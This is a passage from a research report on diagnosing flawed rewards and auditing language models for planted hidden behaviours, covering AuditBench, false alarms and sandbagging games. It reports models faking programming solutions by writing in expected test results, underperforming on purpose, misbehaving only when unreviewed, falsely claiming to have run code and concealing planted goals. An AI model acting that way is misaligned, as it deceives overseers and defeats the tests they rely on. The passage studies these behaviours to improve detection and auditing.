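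### Why good evidence didn't produce the right answer

Tools that revealed useful evidence often failed to help the investigator, partly because it didn't use them. In two thirds of the runs that offered a simple version of text completion, the investigator never tried it.

Some tools also misled the investigator. An earlier honesty tool made models admit to misconduct they had not committed, and the investigator followed these false leads. Its success rate fell to 22.3 percent, well below the rate with no tool. Another tool supplied summaries of conversations from a separate automated audit. When the investigator read them, it questioned the model about a third as often as it otherwise would. In half of these runs, it used its questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that had little to do with the planted behaviours.

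Even when the evidence was relevant, the investigator had to interpret it. One model had learned to fake solutions to impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A tool that inspects a model's internal activity correctly pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked only general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for faked results. Recognising evidence for a known answer is much easier than thinking of the answer, so a tool can seem excellent to its makers, who know what to look for, but do little for someone who doesn't.

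### What these success rates leave out

The AuditBench rates are a poor guide to how often designers would correctly identify an omitted objective. The researchers planted each behaviour, so each model contained something specific to find. When a reward merely ignores a value, training may leave no trace of that value in the model.

The investigator also only had to identify the behaviour. An answer such as "this model flatters people" describes the anomaly, but the designers would still have to work out what the reward lacked. Shenoy and colleagues tested their add-on with a model trained to exploit 52 supposed biases of reward models. The add-on revealed 16 of the 52 behaviours but never their aim, which was to score well with reward models.

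Allowing ten guesses is also lenient, because designers can't add ten terms to a reward and count it as a success if one was right. AuditBench doesn't report how often the investigator's first choice was correct.

The way researchers plant a behaviour may also make it unusually easy to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often under every method. Tools that read a model's internal activity still did much better on some versions than on others. The quirks were often hardest to find when the researchers mixed them into the model's ordinary preference training, which is closer to how a faulty reward would introduce a quirk.

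### False alarms

Every AuditBench model had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show what the investigator would report about a model without one. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) checked this with a different automated auditor. The auditor read 50 answers from a model, then either gave one description of the model's hidden behaviour or concluded that it had none.

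The original model had no planted behaviour, but the auditor correctly concluded this in only 8 percent of trials when the model's instructions forbade it to deny having a goal. With two other sets of instructions, the auditor was right in 49 and 53 percent of trials. Under the instructions that forbade denial, the false alarms usually described a vague goal of keeping users engaged, which the model had invented under pressure.

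With those same instructions, the auditor described the planted behaviour exactly in 62 percent of trials on 14 of the AuditBench models. These models were among the easiest to audit because they had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker concealment training. The auditor reports a hidden goal in nearly every model, so that report alone is almost uninformative here, but a specific description is more informative.

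An investigator could report an unexpected but genuine problem and still be marked wrong, because Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks their original model already had.

Comparing a suspect model with a matched control helps to identify methods that flag every model. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions implied that nobody would review the answers, and five similar models that never misbehaved. Ten standard methods of provoking a model into revealing hidden misbehaviour produced signs of it at indistinguishable rates in both groups.

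Kane and colleagues then trained a small share of each model's parameters on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour. The models that already had the behaviour learned it faster. The method also worked on a public model known to claim falsely, in rare cases, that it had run code. Training 5 percent of the parameters of an add-on to that model produced 64 percent as much of this behaviour as training all of them. For two behaviours the model wasn't known to have, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, the figure was zero. These comparisons serve the same purpose as the irrelevant term in a retraining test, but an investigator has to suspect a particular behaviour before using them.

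A modest difference between suspect and control models may not be enough to confirm a diagnosis. Shenoy and colleagues applied their add-on to two models that other researchers had trained to underperform deliberately. An admission of something like this appeared in 33.0 percent of their responses, compared with 15.8 percent for models without that training. One such admission would raise a 30 percent suspicion to only 47 percent, about as much as the weaker test in the earlier example. The rate over many responses is more informative, because no model in the comparison group had a rate as high as the two suspect models.

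### Tests with planted reward faults

A benchmark for reward diagnosis would plant the fault in the reward instead of in the model. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, have designed one, called EvalXRL, but their paper has no results yet. A language model receives a faulty agent and a tool for explaining the agent's behaviour. It can inspect the code, run experiments and retrain the agent. Its score is

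(performance after repair − faulty performance) / (normal performance − faulty performance)

limited to the range from 0 to 1. Rachum and colleagues plan to compare each tool with two alternatives, having no tool and having a plain description of the fault. If the language model can't repair the agent even with the description, the difficulty lies in the repair and not in the diagnosis.

Several of the planned faults produce similar behaviour. In a grid with large and small treasures, an agent may settle for small ones because the reward doesn't distinguish the two sizes, because someone cut the value of the large ones from 10 to 1.5, or because the agent discounts the future too heavily. Only the first two are faults in the reward. Rachum and colleagues predict that some tools will make repairs worse by drawing attention to a real symptom that isn't the cause.

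EvalXRL, however, measures repair and doesn't score whether the language model identified the cause. The tests of IR³ and Obj-Disco on known rewards measured how well these methods recovered what a reward contained, not what it lacked. None of these tests involves removing a term from a known reward and having an investigator name it. The pandemic simulation could be used for such a test, since its proxy lacks only the political cost of lockdowns. A fair test would also include complete rewards, to count false alarms, and accept only one answer.

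### Hindsight and selection

Most of what people know about diagnosing real systems comes from reports written after somebody found an answer, and knowing the answer makes the evidence look clearer than it was. For example, one AuditBench model became drastically more cheerful as a conversation went on. The summaries given to the investigator described this directly, but the investigator still mistook it for sycophancy. Someone who already knew the answer would probably have thought the summaries made it obvious.

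*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns about the same problem in research. In its game, one team trained some models to underperform deliberately, and another team tried to identify them. Several techniques looked promising only after the game, when the researchers knew which models these were. The paper doesn't treat those results as strong evidence that the techniques would have worked during the game. With only ten models and one team of investigators, the game was also too small to estimate a detection rate.

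Investigators may try many explanations before one works. Suppose they check 20 candidate omissions, exactly one of which is right, with the stronger test from the earlier example. The right one passes 90 percent of the time, but an average of 0.95 wrong ones also pass. A candidate that passes therefore has about a 49 percent chance of being right, not 89 percent. Readers told only about the candidate that passed can't make this correction.

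Testing the surviving candidates again on fresh evidence would help. A candidate that passed a second, independent test of the same strength would have a 94 percent chance of being right. Pope and colleagues build a similar safeguard into their method. They use some prompts to form hypotheses and others to test them, do not tell the language model that scores the answers which model wrote each one, and set a stricter standard when they test more hypotheses. In trials where a change to a model did not affect its answers to the test prompts, the method reported no spurious differences.

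Published incidents are also a selected group. If a company investigated 100 anomalies, found the cause of 40 and published 10 of those, every published report would name a cause, and outsiders could not tell that most investigations had failed. The three investigations of deployed systems are examples of how a diagnosis can succeed, but they can't be used to estimate the success rate.

Investigators are even less likely to publicly report wrong diagnoses than unsolved cases, because they must first discover the mistake and then admit it, as Jueng did after misreading the pit worth 5. Outsiders can find some of these mistakes by repeating the tests. In five of the 30 works that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed, a correction lowered true reward in at least one setting. For two of the five, the evidence came from Lamparth and colleagues' own re-evaluation.
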